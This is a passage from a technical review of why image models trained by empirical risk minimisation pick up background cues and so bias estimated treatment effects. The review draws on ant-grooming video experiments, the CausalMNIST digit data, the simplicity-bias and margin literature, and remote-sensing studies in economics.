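The first version of the paper describes the problem using two overlapping sets of models, those that minimise the loss in the training experiment and those that minimise it in the target experiment. The correct rule is in both sets. ERM guarantees only a model from the first set, and nothing in the loss favours models that are in both.

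Cadei and colleagues point out that a perfect encoder would not solve this. They imagine one in which part of the representation contains all the information about the outcome and, given the outcome, none about the settings. The rest can still describe the settings, and a prediction head trained by ERM may use that information.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an extreme example. The inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the label is 1 if the point is in the upper half. All the training points are in the upper left and lower right quarters, and all the target points are in the other two. A model can classify every training point correctly either by checking whether the point is in the upper half or by checking whether it is in the left half. The first rule also works for every target point, but the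 second misclassifies them all.

This corresponds to a training experiment where all the control ants groom and none of the treated ants do, followed by a target experiment where the reverse is true. Johansson and colleagues point out that the labelled training points and unlabelled target points cannot show which rule is correct. Any method would need a further assumption.

Ahuja and colleagues show that data from more training environments may not help either. In their example, a genuine feature always equals the label, and a spurious feature usually does. Both features are 0 or 1. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts 1 if the weighted sum is at least half the sum of the weights. It makes no training errors if the genuine feature's weight is larger than the absolute value of the spurious feature's weight.

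For example, weights of 1 on the genuine feature and 0.5 on the spurious one give a threshold of 0.75. If the spurious feature takes the value 5 in a new environment, it contributes 2.5 to the sum, and the classifier predicts 1 whatever the genuine feature is. Even infinitely many training environments would not rule this classifier out if the features were 0 or 1 in all of them. Choosing the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes would give the right answer here, but Ahuja and colleagues say this does not work in general.

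It has been proved that, for linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee success in new environments without some assumption about overlapping support. For linear regression, some methods have guarantees without such an assumption.

### Treatments that look alike

If the target experiment used the same treatment under the same conditions, treated ants would not groom there either, and the missing frames would do no harm. For the model to fail, something has to change the link between the cue and the outcome without changing the cue.

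Cadei and colleagues give the example of a training experiment and a target experiment that treat ants with different kinds of visible particle that look the same. If the training particle prevents a behaviour completely and the target particle does not, the target footage will show treated ants performing that behaviour, a combination absent from the training footage.

The same can happen with settings other than the treatment. Cadei and colleagues mention artificial light and sunlight, which may look the same on camera but affect the ants differently. Unrecorded settings can also cause this. For instance, if the treated ants in the training experiment were all young, and only older ants groom after this treatment, the same treatment could produce new combinations in a target experiment with older ants.

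This problem can arise even when a setting doesn't determine the outcome completely. If the outcome has more than two values, it is enough that one of them never occurs with a particular setting. CausalMNIST, a synthetic dataset built by Cadei and colleagues, has many such gaps. It consists of images of handwritten digits with three settings: background colour, pen colour, and whether there is padding around the digit. In the training data, each setting that is switched on adds a random number from 0 to 3 to the digit.

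When all three are off, as in 24.5% of the training images, the digit is therefore always 0. A model could classify all of these images correctly from the background, pen and padding alone. In each of the four shifted target experiments, other digits also appear with these settings, up to 3 in two of them and up to 6 in the other two. The paper suggests that a change in the brand of pen could explain the different effects, because the colours would stay the same but people would choose different numbers to write.

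These failures with unlimited data occur only if a combination has zero probability in training. If the treated ants groomed in 0.1% of their frames, the rule that uses the drop would have a small but positive loss, and ERM with unlimited data would reject it. In practice, the difference between zero and a small probability is less clear. Suppose half of the 158,400 labelled frames in the newer ant footage showed treated ants, and they groomed in 0.1% of those. That would be about 79 frames, which at two frames per second could be a single bout of 40 seconds. A model could ignore those frames with almost no increase in loss, or learn features specific to that bout.

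Veitch and colleagues use a related condition in one of their theorems, called *overlap*, which requires every value of Z in the training data to occur with at least two different outcomes. For a binary outcome such as grooming, this rules out exactly the kind of gap described here.

### When the encoder loses part of the signal

A model can also fail because the encoder's representation, φ(X), may be the same for several different frames. Johansson and colleagues show why this matters. For a representation r, the probability of the outcome in the target experiment is an average over all the frames that the encoder represents as r:

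P′(Y | φ(X) = r) = Σ P(Y|x) P′(x) / Σ P′(x), with both sums over the frames x for which φ(x) = r

The paper uses integrals, but the idea is the same. The weights P′(x) depend on how common each frame is in the target experiment. If the encoder gives grooming frames and other frames the same representation, the average can change even though P(Y|x) stays the same for each frame.

Suppose every frame clearly shows whether the ants are grooming, but the encoder preserves only the drop and a rough impression of the ants' posture, which matches their true behaviour 80% of the time. The head then has the same information as in the earlier example. Among frames that the encoder represents as "drop, heads touching", 30.8% show grooming in training and 80% do in the target experiment. The model's estimated effect is −0.33 instead of 0. This time the experiments are similar, and a person watching the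 original video would get the right answer.

More labelled frames will not help if the encoder stays fixed, because the head cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. Training the encoder on the ant footage as well, or using a different encoder, might help.

An encoder may also capture the signal better for some ants than for others, a possibility that Cadei and colleagues raise in an appendix. Suppose it detects all the grooming in the control groups but misses a fifth of it in the treated groups because the drop obscures the ants' mouthparts. If both groups groom half the time, the model will detect grooming in 50% of control frames and 40% of treated frames. This gives an apparent effect of −0.10, even if the head does not use the drop as evidence.

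The table lists the three ways in which a visible setting can lead to a false effect despite unlimited training data:

| Cause of the failure | Are the experiments similar? | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is noisy, and its link with a visible setting changes | No, because P(Y\|X) changes | No. More data from the training experiment make the estimate of the old link more precise |
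| The outcome is recoverable, but some combinations of setting and outcome never occur in training | Yes | Only if the new data include the missing combinations |
| The encoder discards part of the signal | Yes for the original frames, but P(Y\|φ(X)) can change | Not if only the head is trained. Data that improve the encoder may help |

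## Why do trained models pick up background cues?

In a small sample of labelled video, a cue can correlate with the outcome by chance, even if the setting behind it has no effect on the ants. Cadei and colleagues give the example of the pen lines in ISTAnt, which reveal which of the nine grid positions a frame comes from. If the labelled sample is too small, a behaviour may hardly ever occur in one position, and the model may learn not to predict it there.

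### How easily nine videos mislead

Suppose the team has labelled only the first batch, which contains one video per position. Position makes no difference to the ants, but any video has a 10% chance of being a quiet one, with almost no grooming (the numbers here are invented). The chance that at least one of the nine positions has a quiet video is

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

An accidental link between pen lines and grooming is therefore more likely than not. If 20% of videos are quiet, the chance rises to 87%.

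More batches quickly reduce this risk. After two batches, a position looks quiet only if both of its videos are quiet, and the chance that this happens in at least one position is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. After five, it is below 0.01%. Cadei and colleagues trained on all 44 usable videos of their newer experiment, nearly five per position, so they were much better protected than a team with a single batch would be.

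In a single batch, the pen lines also reveal the treatment, because each position holds one group of ants and each group receives one treatment. A model could pick up the treatment's effect from the lines even if the treatments themselves look identical on video. In the next batch, random assignment would put different treatments in those positions.

### Why thousands of frames do not help

At two labelled frames per second, a half-hour video gives 3,600 frames, and nine videos give 32,400. That sounds like plenty. But suppose the ants groom in 30% of frames in the long run at every position, and individual videos vary around this with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 3,600 frames measure the share of grooming in their own video very precisely. Even if they were independent of each other, the sampling error would be only about 0.8 points. As an estimate of the long-run share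 at that position, however, the video's average has a standard deviation of

√(15² + 0.8²) = 15.02 points

Labelling all 30 frames per second would reduce this to 15.00. Filming five videos per position would reduce it to 6.7.

ERM minimises the average loss over all frames without accounting for which video each frame came from, so a model can lower its training loss by learning these accidental differences. On frames that hide the ants, always predicting 30% gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Predicting each position's average instead lowers the error to about 0.1875 on the training videos but raises it to about 0.2325 on a new batch.

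Models are commonly checked for accuracy on random frames, and Cadei and colleagues used 1,000. If the frames come from the training videos, this check would miss a model's reliance on the pen lines, because the lines predict grooming as well in those frames as they did in training. Holding out a whole batch would expose the problem, but a team with only one labelled batch needs it for training.

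### Simple features come first

When a frame hides the outcome, the model has no better predictor than the cue. Models also learn shortcuts when the image shows the outcome clearly. One explanation is that networks learn simple features first. Pen lines are a simpler feature than grooming because they stay in the same place from frame to frame, whereas grooming involves two ants that can be anywhere in the container and at any angle.

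Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when a simple feature competes with a complex one. They counted a feature as simpler if a model using it alone could separate two classes with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces.

In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. The team trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these images, then randomised one half at a time. Randomising the vehicles made no difference to the predictions, but the networks were reduced to guessing when the digits were randomised. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

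These networks lost no accuracy by ignoring the vehicles, because the digits always predicted the label. A second experiment, on synthetic data, gives stronger evidence because relying on the simple feature did reduce accuracy. The simple feature allowed an accuracy of only 95%, while each of the complex ones allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, and their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Without the simple feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%. The networks that had the simple feature reached at least 98.4% accuracy on the training data, so they had also fitted many of the examples for which that feature was no use, but in a way that did not generalise to new data.

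All this evidence comes from constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that earlier work used such datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. In a real video frame, it is hard to say how much simpler the pen lines are than the grooming. The answer also depends on the encoder. If its representation clearly encodes contact between ants, grooming could be the simpler feature.

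### How repeated frames strengthen a cue

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average loss. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows how this can leave a model using a cue it does not need.

Their simplest example has two features, a signal and a cue, each either +1 or −1. The signal always equals the label, and the cue equals it in a share p of the training examples. A linear model multiplies the signal by a weight a and the cue by a weight b, then adds the results. Its *margin* on an example is this sum times the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If the loss is e^(−margin) and both weights start at zero, then after training for a time t:

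a + b = ln(1 + 2pt)

a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Suppose the cue is right in 10 out of 11 examples. The weight on the cue soon levels off near ½ ln 10, or 1.15. The weight on the signal keeps growing, but increasingly slowly, because the steps shrink as the loss falls. The cue's weight is 18% of the signal's at t = 1,000 and still 9% at t = 1,000,000.

This model classifies all the training examples correctly, and would still do so if the cue reversed. It makes mistakes if the cue becomes much stronger than in training or the signal much fainter, as could happen if a higher rim partly hid the ants.

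Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks. They built a balanced dataset in which each image appeared once with a cue that matched its label and once with a cue that did not. They then copied the matching versions until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies added no new images, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

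Video produces near-duplicate frames. If two ants groom for five minutes without moving much, the result is 600 nearly identical labelled frames, all with the same pen lines.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can rely on a cue and still fit the training examples for which the cue is wrong, by memorising them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair. They gave each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender the same total weight in the loss, so that the larger groups would not dominate it.

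The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. The largest networks had a lower average error, but their error rate on their worst group was above 60%. They made no mistakes on the training photographs, including those of blond men, but the way they had fitted those photographs did not work on new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples that each solution needs to memorise. Suppose a cue is right in 900 out of 1,000 training frames, and the signal is clear enough in only 800. A model that relies on the cue has to memorise the other 100 frames, compared with 200 for a model that relies on the signal. If training tends towards solutions that memorise less, the model will learn to rely on the cue. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones when they replaced the cue with noise or made the groups equal in size.

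The ant models have room to memorise. Cadei and colleagues tested encoders including ViT-B, which normally produces 768 numbers per image. With that output, the prediction head has about 263,000 weights, while a single batch has 32,400 frames. But a smaller head would not necessarily solve the problem. Sagawa and colleagues found that model size had an effect when training gave rare groups extra weight, but with plain ERM the worst group did badly whatever the model's size.

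Their account also requires the signal to be less informative than the cue in the training data, so it does not explain why a model would rely on a cue when the signal is perfect.

### Why large margins can favour the cue

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed a case where the signal predicts the label perfectly and is as simple as the cue, and the model has fewer weights than there are examples. Each example has 300 numbers. One is the signal, which always equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is the cue, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise.

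A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the cue had the right sign only 10% of the time. A model that used only the signal would have scored 100%.

Trained models pick up background cues because of the loss they minimise. Log loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every training example correctly. In the long run, a linear model approaches the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights overall among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

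A solution with small weights relies on the cue here because the cue's values are larger than the signal's. To produce a margin of 1, the signal needs a weight of 1 and the cue only 0.1. The cue has the wrong sign in about 100 training examples, and the model fits these with the help of the noise. The noise is different in new data, so this part of the solution fails. The model classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the cue had the right sign, but only about 30% when it had the wrong one.

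Nagarajan and colleagues found a related problem that can occur even when the cue does not have large values. In real image data, a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples, perhaps because a larger sample contains a greater number of difficult ones. Few examples contradict the cue, so small weights are enough to separate them. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for most examples and details of the image for the exceptions.

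They prove a lower bound on the cue's weight for a class of simple tasks with a linear classifier and a cue of +1 or −1:

b ≥ 1 − 2√r

Here r is the overall size of the weights that the classifier would need for the exceptions alone, divided by the size it would need for all the examples, both without the cue. If r is 1/16, b is at least 0.5. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1, which is enough to remove the margin of the examples closest to the boundary.

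These proofs concern linear models, but there is some evidence that margins also matter in large networks. Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes a threshold, which discourages the model from giving some examples much larger margins than others. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, while four versions of the new loss reached 79.4% to 82.8%. These figures are averages of only two runs, and ERM's accuracy varied widely between them. Even if the new loss reduces the problem, that doesn't prove that large margins caused it.

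In the same experiments, ERM's accuracy on the worst group in CelebA varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, which researchers often treat as technical details. The 72.8% came from choosing these settings by accuracy on the worst group. When the team chose them by average accuracy over the two hair colours, as someone unaware of the cue might, accuracy on the worst group was 57.5%.

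Average test performance can also mislead because a cue can improve predictions on data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test performance and avoiding such cues for a form of linear regression.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations can make classifiers fail in more than one way, even in the simplest tasks, and that a single remedy may not be enough.

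### What pretrained encoders know about the camera

A team that uses a pretrained encoder also inherits whatever the encoder learned from its pretraining images. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that encoders respond to traces left by the type of camera and the compression of the image file, which people generally cannot see. Two photographs can have more similar representations because they come from the same type of camera, regardless of what they show.

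In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of this sensitivity and found that subjects and camera settings are correlated in large collections of web images. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. A network that learns to predict the subject can therefore improve its predictions by using traces the lens leaves in the image.

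Their main experiment isolates the cue unusually well. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a standard training set of photographs. They then recompressed the images, varying the share that received their class's setting and giving the rest a random one. The photographs and labels stayed the same, so only the link between compression and class changed.

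When there was no link, the JPEG setting was almost impossible to predict from the network's representation, and it became easier to predict as the link grew stronger. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the team had not manipulated, such as resizing and the make of the camera.

A strong link reduced accuracy on the original test images but increased it on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. Someone who tested only on those compressed images would have missed that the network had become worse at recognising objects.

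The natural links between JPEG settings and classes are much weaker than the strongest artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measure 0.047 in the standard ImageNet set and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces. This comparison is less conclusive because the two sets also differ in size and content, and the training methods differed slightly.

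To study camera settings, the team trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images each. The association between caption topics and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 in the three sets. Traces of the camera settings interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the set with the strongest association. However, selecting images to change the association can also change the mix of topics.

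DINOv2, one of the encoders in the ant experiments, is among the least sensitive to these traces. Its training included random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale. When Stojnić and colleagues added the same three changes to another network's training, that network became much less sensitive. This is little evidence that the changes would also reduce sensitivity to the pen lines, which remain visible in a greyscale image.

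The training method can also affect how much a network uses the visible background. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared three models that had the same architecture but were trained differently. On one set of images, DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, relied less on regions outside the object than the other two did.

Within one batch of ant videos, camera traces cannot be used to infer the position, because a single camera films all nine groups. But the traces can differ between the two experiments, whose footage differs in lighting and resolution. A feature that changes between experiments can cause errors even if it is unrelated to the outcome in training. Nagarajan and colleagues added the same line to every image in a set of small photographs, whatever its label, and made the line brighter in the test images. A standard image network's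 accuracy dropped by at least 27%.

### Isolating the cue in real data

Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell how much of a model's error comes from a cue. In a standard example, which Nagarajan and colleagues take from a 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues on recognising animals in unfamiliar places, cows mostly appear on grass and camels mostly appear on sand. A model that uses the background will do badly on a photograph of a cow in the desert, but that photograph may also differ from the usual ones in lighting, distance and the cow's pose.

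The same difficulty affects CounterAnimals, a benchmark for CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. The benchmark divides photographs into an easy and a hard group according to CLIP's accuracy, and the hard group is meant to show the effect of unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that accuracy is an inadequate measure of this effect, because a model may misclassify a photograph when it confuses two similar classes, whatever the background. The paper argues for controlled changes to one visual factor at a time, and uses a new dataset built this way to test 18 versions of CLIP.

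Larger models that answer questions about images have shown similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in realistic questions and tested 15 such models on them. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns absent from those examples but reduced overall performance.

The problem also occurs in biology, where models are trained to estimate age from molecular data such as gene activity or chemical marks on DNA. Ageing changes the molecules, so this is anticausal prediction. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, report that such models often fail on new data because of attributes such as tissue, sex or race. The best known, Steve Horvath's epigenetic clock, has performed very well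 on many new groups of people, but less well on some ethnic groups that were not in its training data.

A model that predicts age from molecular marks may lose accuracy on a new population because it learned a shortcut. If the people from one ethnic group in the training data were mostly old, the model could treat molecular traces of ancestry as evidence of age. The same marks may also change at different rates in different populations. In that case P(X|Y), the distribution of marks at a given age, differs between populations, and a model that ignored ancestry completely would still make errors. A drop in accuracy is consistent with both explanations, so to separate them researchers would need to compare people of the same age across populations, or retrain the model on data in which age and ancestry are unrelated.

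## How do shortcuts distort an estimated treatment effect?

A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so errors that are equal in both arms of an experiment cancel out. If a model overstates grooming by 5 percentage points in every group of ants, the estimated effect is still right. If it overstates grooming only in the treated groups, the estimate is wrong by 5 points. In their 2024 paper on ISTAnt, Cadei and colleagues call this error the *treatment effect bias* (TEB). For a model f, it is

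TEB = (E[f(X) | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 1)]) − (E[f(X) | do(T = 0)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)])

Each bracket is the model's average error in one arm. Rearranging the terms gives the effect computed from the predictions minus the true effect.

### How much bias an error rate allows

Suppose a model labels each frame 0 or 1 and gets a share ε of them wrong. Let e₁ and e₀ be its error rates in the treated and control arms, and let π be the share of frames that come from treated groups. Then

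ε = π e₁ + (1 − π) e₀

The average error in an arm cannot exceed the arm's error rate, and it equals that rate only if all the mistakes go in the same direction. The bias is therefore at most e₁ + e₀. For a fixed ε, this sum is largest when all the mistakes fall in the smaller arm, where each one moves the average most:

|TEB| ≤ ε / min(π, 1 − π)

With 5% errors, the bias can reach 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 in a balanced trial. If one arm holds only 10% of the units, the bias can reach 0.50, because all the errors could fall in that arm and make half of its frames wrong in the same direction. ISTAnt has 24 videos of one treatment and 20 of the other, so its limit at the same error rate is 0.11.

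Mistakes unrelated to the treatment do much less harm. A model that mislabelled a random 5% of frames would shrink the estimate of a 10-point effect to 9 points.

A shortcut can concentrate a model's mistakes in one arm of the experiment. The earlier rule, which predicted no grooming whenever there was a drop of liquid, was wrong on a quarter of the target frames, all of which showed treated ants grooming. Its bias was −0.5, which is the worst case the formula allows (0.25/0.5 in magnitude).

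### What 6,480 models did on the ant videos

To see how large the bias is in practice, Cadei and colleagues trained models on some of the ISTAnt videos, estimated the effect over all 44, and compared it with the effect from the human labels. They used two frames per second, or 52,800 in total. The number of models comes from combining:

- six encoders
- three ways of reading out each encoder's representation
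- two ways of defining the outcome (grooming by either nestmate, or by each one separately)
- two sizes of prediction head
- three learning rates
- five random seeds
- six choices of which videos had labels

They describe the models as fine-tuned, but the encoders stayed fixed and only the heads learned from the ants. The six choices of labelled videos were:

| How the team chose the labelled videos | Many labels | Few labels |
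|---|---|---|
| At random | 35 videos | 9 videos |
| By batch | Batches 1 to 4 (35 videos) | Batch 1 (9 videos) |
| By position | Every position except 8 (39 videos) | Position 1 (5 videos) |

With few labels, labelling a random selection of videos gave estimates more closely centred on the true effect. The team then tested whether the average bias of the 200 most accurate models was zero for each way of selecting videos. The bias differed significantly from zero in five of the six cases. The exception was selection by batch with many labels (p = 0.056), so random labelling had no clear advantage when most videos had labels.

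These tests are less informative than their p-values suggest. The 200 models in each case learned from the same videos, since a new random seed changes only how the head is trained. The comparison of labelling methods therefore rests on one set of videos per cell of the table. The estimates also included the training videos, which made up at least 80% of the frames when there were many labels, so the bias on entirely new footage could be larger.

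A replication with handwritten digits avoids the problem of a single draw by using 100 generated datasets for each condition. The treatment, changing the background from red to green, raised the chance of a digit above 3 by 40 percentage points if the pen was white and by 20 if it was black, for an average of 30. In one condition, the labelled images all had black pens, so the networks were trained only on images where the effect was 20 points. The average bias differed from zero in that condition with both 1,800 and 12,000 labels. It also differed from zero with 12,000 randomly chosen labels.

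There is some evidence that background cues played a part in the ant videos. One encoder, MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches of images, did clearly worse than the other five. The distance between its representations of labelled and unlabelled frames was 761 for the split by position, 275 for the random split and 212 for the split by batch. The researchers suspect that MAE represents the background at the expense of the ants, which are small. For all six encoders, the distance was largest for the split by position, although that split also separates off fewer videos than the others. The distances show that the representations contain information about position, but not that the heads used it.

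### Why accuracy was a poor guide

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not the direction of its errors or the arm in which they occur. Cadei and colleagues found no correlation between balanced accuracy and bias once balanced accuracy exceeded about 90%, so even some of the most accurate ant models gave badly wrong estimates of the effect.

They also ranked 1,620 models trained with few labels, using 1,000 random frames from the unlabelled videos as a validation set. The table shows how well each validation measure predicted the size of the bias over the whole dataset. A rank correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect ordering, and 0 no relationship:

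| Measure on the validation frames | Rank correlation with the size of the bias |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | −0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | −0.42 |
| Size of the treatment effect bias | 0.56 |

More accurate models tended to have less bias, but the correlation was weak. Measuring accuracy on every frame in the dataset did not strengthen it (−0.31). Balanced accuracy on the validation frames correlated almost perfectly with balanced accuracy on the whole dataset (0.98), so a shortage of validation frames does not explain the weak correlation with bias.

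When the labels came from a single batch, the model with the best validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18%. Choosing the model with the smallest validation bias reduced the underestimate to 11%. But this choice requires labels from the videos in question, which an unlabelled experiment does not have.

### What a correct effect requires

The 2025 paper on the two ant experiments relies on a condition called *conditional calibration*. A model g satisfies it if, for every combination of settings z that occurs in the target experiment,

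E[g(X) | Z = z] = E[Y | Z = z]

The model can be wrong about individual frames as long as its errors average out separately within groups such as treated ants in bright light and control ants in bright light.

To see why this is enough, split Z into the treatment T and the other settings W. The average prediction in arm t is then

E[g(X) | T = t] = Σ_w P(w | T = t) E[g(X) | T = t, W = w]

= Σ_w P(w | T = t) E[Y | T = t, W = w]

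= E[Y | T = t]

The second line uses conditional calibration. Subtracting the control arm from the treated arm gives E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0], which equals the ATE in a randomised experiment. If the experimenters had given the treatment more often in bright light, they could use the weights P(w) in both arms instead. This also gives the ATE if W includes everything that influenced the assignment and both treatments occur under every setting.

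Conditional calibration is sufficient for a correct ATE estimate, but not necessary. A model that overstates grooming by the same amount in both arms also gives the correct effect. But errors that cancel over the whole experiment may not cancel within each lighting condition, so a researcher who wants separate effects for bright and dim light cannot rely on that cancellation.

Epidemiologists call this problem *differential measurement error*, which means that the error in a measured outcome depends on the treatment even among people with the same true outcome. For example, a doctor who knows which patients received a new drug may record fewer symptoms in them, so trials blind their assessors. A visible drop of liquid can likewise indicate the treatment to a model, so the model's errors may also depend on the treatment.

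For a binary outcome, let a_t be the model's average prediction for frames with grooming in arm t, b_t its average prediction for frames without grooming, and p_t the true share of frames with grooming. Then

average prediction in arm t = b_t + (a_t − b_t) p_t

If a and b are the same in both arms, the error is non-differential, and the estimated effect is (a − b) times the true one. This can make the estimate too small, but a true effect of zero is still estimated as zero. If a or b differs between the arms, the estimate can be nonzero even when the treatment has no effect.

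The earlier example with a noisy signal and a drop is one such case. For control ants, the average prediction was 0.68 in grooming frames and 0.32 in the others. For treated ants, the averages were 0.25 and 0.08. The lower predictions for treated ants produced the false effect of −0.33.

### A model that cannot see the treatment

Removing every cue to the treatment makes the error non-differential, but the estimate can still shrink towards zero, as it did in the earlier example without a drop. To see why with symmetrical numbers, suppose again that the ants' heads touch in 80% of grooming frames and 20% of the others. If half of the training frames show grooming, the best predictions are 0.8 when the heads touch and 0.2 when they do not. In the target experiment, the treated ants groom in 70% of frames and the control ants in 30%, and nothing in the picture reveals which ants were treated.

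| Arm | True share of grooming | Share of frames with touching heads | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.572 |
| Control | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.428 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.144 |

The estimated effect is 0.144 instead of 0.40. The imperfect signal multiplies the true effect by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the model's hedged predictions multiply it by another 0.6.

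An ordinary calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the model is calibrated for the experiment as a whole but not for either arm. Half of the target frames show grooming, as in training, and grooming occurs in exactly 80% of the frames for which the model predicts 0.8. Among these frames, 90% of those from the treated arm show grooming, compared with 63% of those from the control arm.

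### Probabilities or hard labels

Many programs turn a predicted probability into a hard label by default, usually with a threshold of 0.5. Cadei and colleagues advise against this. They prove that even if a model's probabilities converge to the true ones, the average of the hard labels generally converges to the wrong value. For example, if every frame in a group has a 30% chance of showing grooming, the average probability is 30% but the average hard label is 0.

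In their simulation, the true effect is 0.218. The predicted probabilities recover it given enough data, while hard labels give 0.260. But the measurement causes the outcome here, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the measurement. The probability of the outcome for a given measurement is therefore the same in both arms, so a model that ignores the treatment is still correct in each arm.

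Anticausal prediction lacks this guarantee. In the example with touching heads, hard labels would be 1 when the heads touch and 0 otherwise, so the estimated effect would be 0.24. This is closer to the true effect of 0.40 than the 0.144 estimated from the model's probabilities. If the model instead predicted the correct probabilities for each arm, the estimate would be 0.40, and converting them to hard labels would make it worse.

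On the ant videos, replacing the models' outputs with hard labels increased the average size of the bias over 9,720 evaluations (t = −10.42). But these outputs were not true probabilities, because the team had given grooming frames extra weight in the loss to make up for their rarity, which pushes predictions upwards. If grooming occurred in 30% of frames, this weighting would turn a true probability of 30% into a prediction of 50%. The digit networks had no such weighting, and for them the difference between probabilities and hard labels was not significant (p = 0.235). Keeping the probabilities is good advice for a model that is calibrated within each arm, but for other models it depends on the case.

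### The same bias in economics

Shrunken effects have practical consequences in economics. Rambachan and colleagues report that half of the surveyed papers average a model's predictions in each arm, and the other half follow a similar logic without an explicit formula. In an October 2025 draft, they add that of the economics papers they found with remotely sensed variables, about 90% used satellite images and about 40% used the variables as the main outcome.

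Their June 2026 draft gives a formula for the bias. As before, P describes the labelled training sample and P′ the target experiment. For a binary outcome, Rambachan and colleagues show that

average prediction in arm t = P′(Y = 1 | T = t) × E′[w_t(X) | Y = 1, T = t]

w_t(x) = [P(Y = 1) / P′(Y = 1 | T = t)] × [P′(x | T = t) / P(x)]

The prediction is right on average if the weights w_t average 1 among the units with Y = 1. For the treated ants, the weight is (0.5/0.7) × (0.62/0.5) = 0.886 for frames with touching heads and (0.5/0.7) × (0.38/0.5) = 0.543 for frames without. The average weight over grooming frames is 0.8 × 0.886 + 0.2 × 0.543 = 0.817, and multiplying this by 0.7 gives the 0.572 in the table.

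Without covariates, this procedure can only shrink an effect, not reverse its sign. The June draft corrects the October draft's claim that the sign can reverse, which was supported by an example in which the bias may be positive or negative. If the outcome rate in that example is a without treatment and b with it, the estimated effect is (b − a) × a/(1 + a). This has the same sign as the true effect, b − a (or is zero if a is zero), and the bias is positive only when the true effect is negative.

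With covariates, however, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign. In an invented example, a programme reduces crop burning by 30 points in cloudy districts and increases it by 10 points in clear ones. Each kind of district holds half of the fields, so the true average effect is a reduction of 10 points. If the predictions preserve 20% of the effect in the cloudy districts, where the images are poor, and 90% in the clear ones, the estimated effects are a reduction of 6 points and an increase of 9, which average to an increase of 1.5 points.

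A model's errors can also vary with the policy itself. Payments to farmers might lead them to buy equipment that is visible from above, and a model could mistake its traces for unburned soil. Rambachan and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Pelletier and colleagues for studies that compare changes over time between treated and untreated places. In these studies, shrinkage is one part of the bias, and the other parts depend on the application and can raise or lower the estimate.

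### Recovering the effect from a stable sensor

The remedy that Rambachan and colleagues propose relies on their assumption that a given outcome looks the same in both samples. It also requires that the treatment affects the image only through the outcome, unless the labelled sample includes both treated and untreated units. Let H(X) be any number computed from the image, such as a brightness score or a model's prediction. For a binary outcome without covariates, the effect is then

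τ = (E′[H(X) | T = 1] − E′[H(X) | T = 0]) / (E[H(X) | Y = 1] − E[H(X) | Y = 0])

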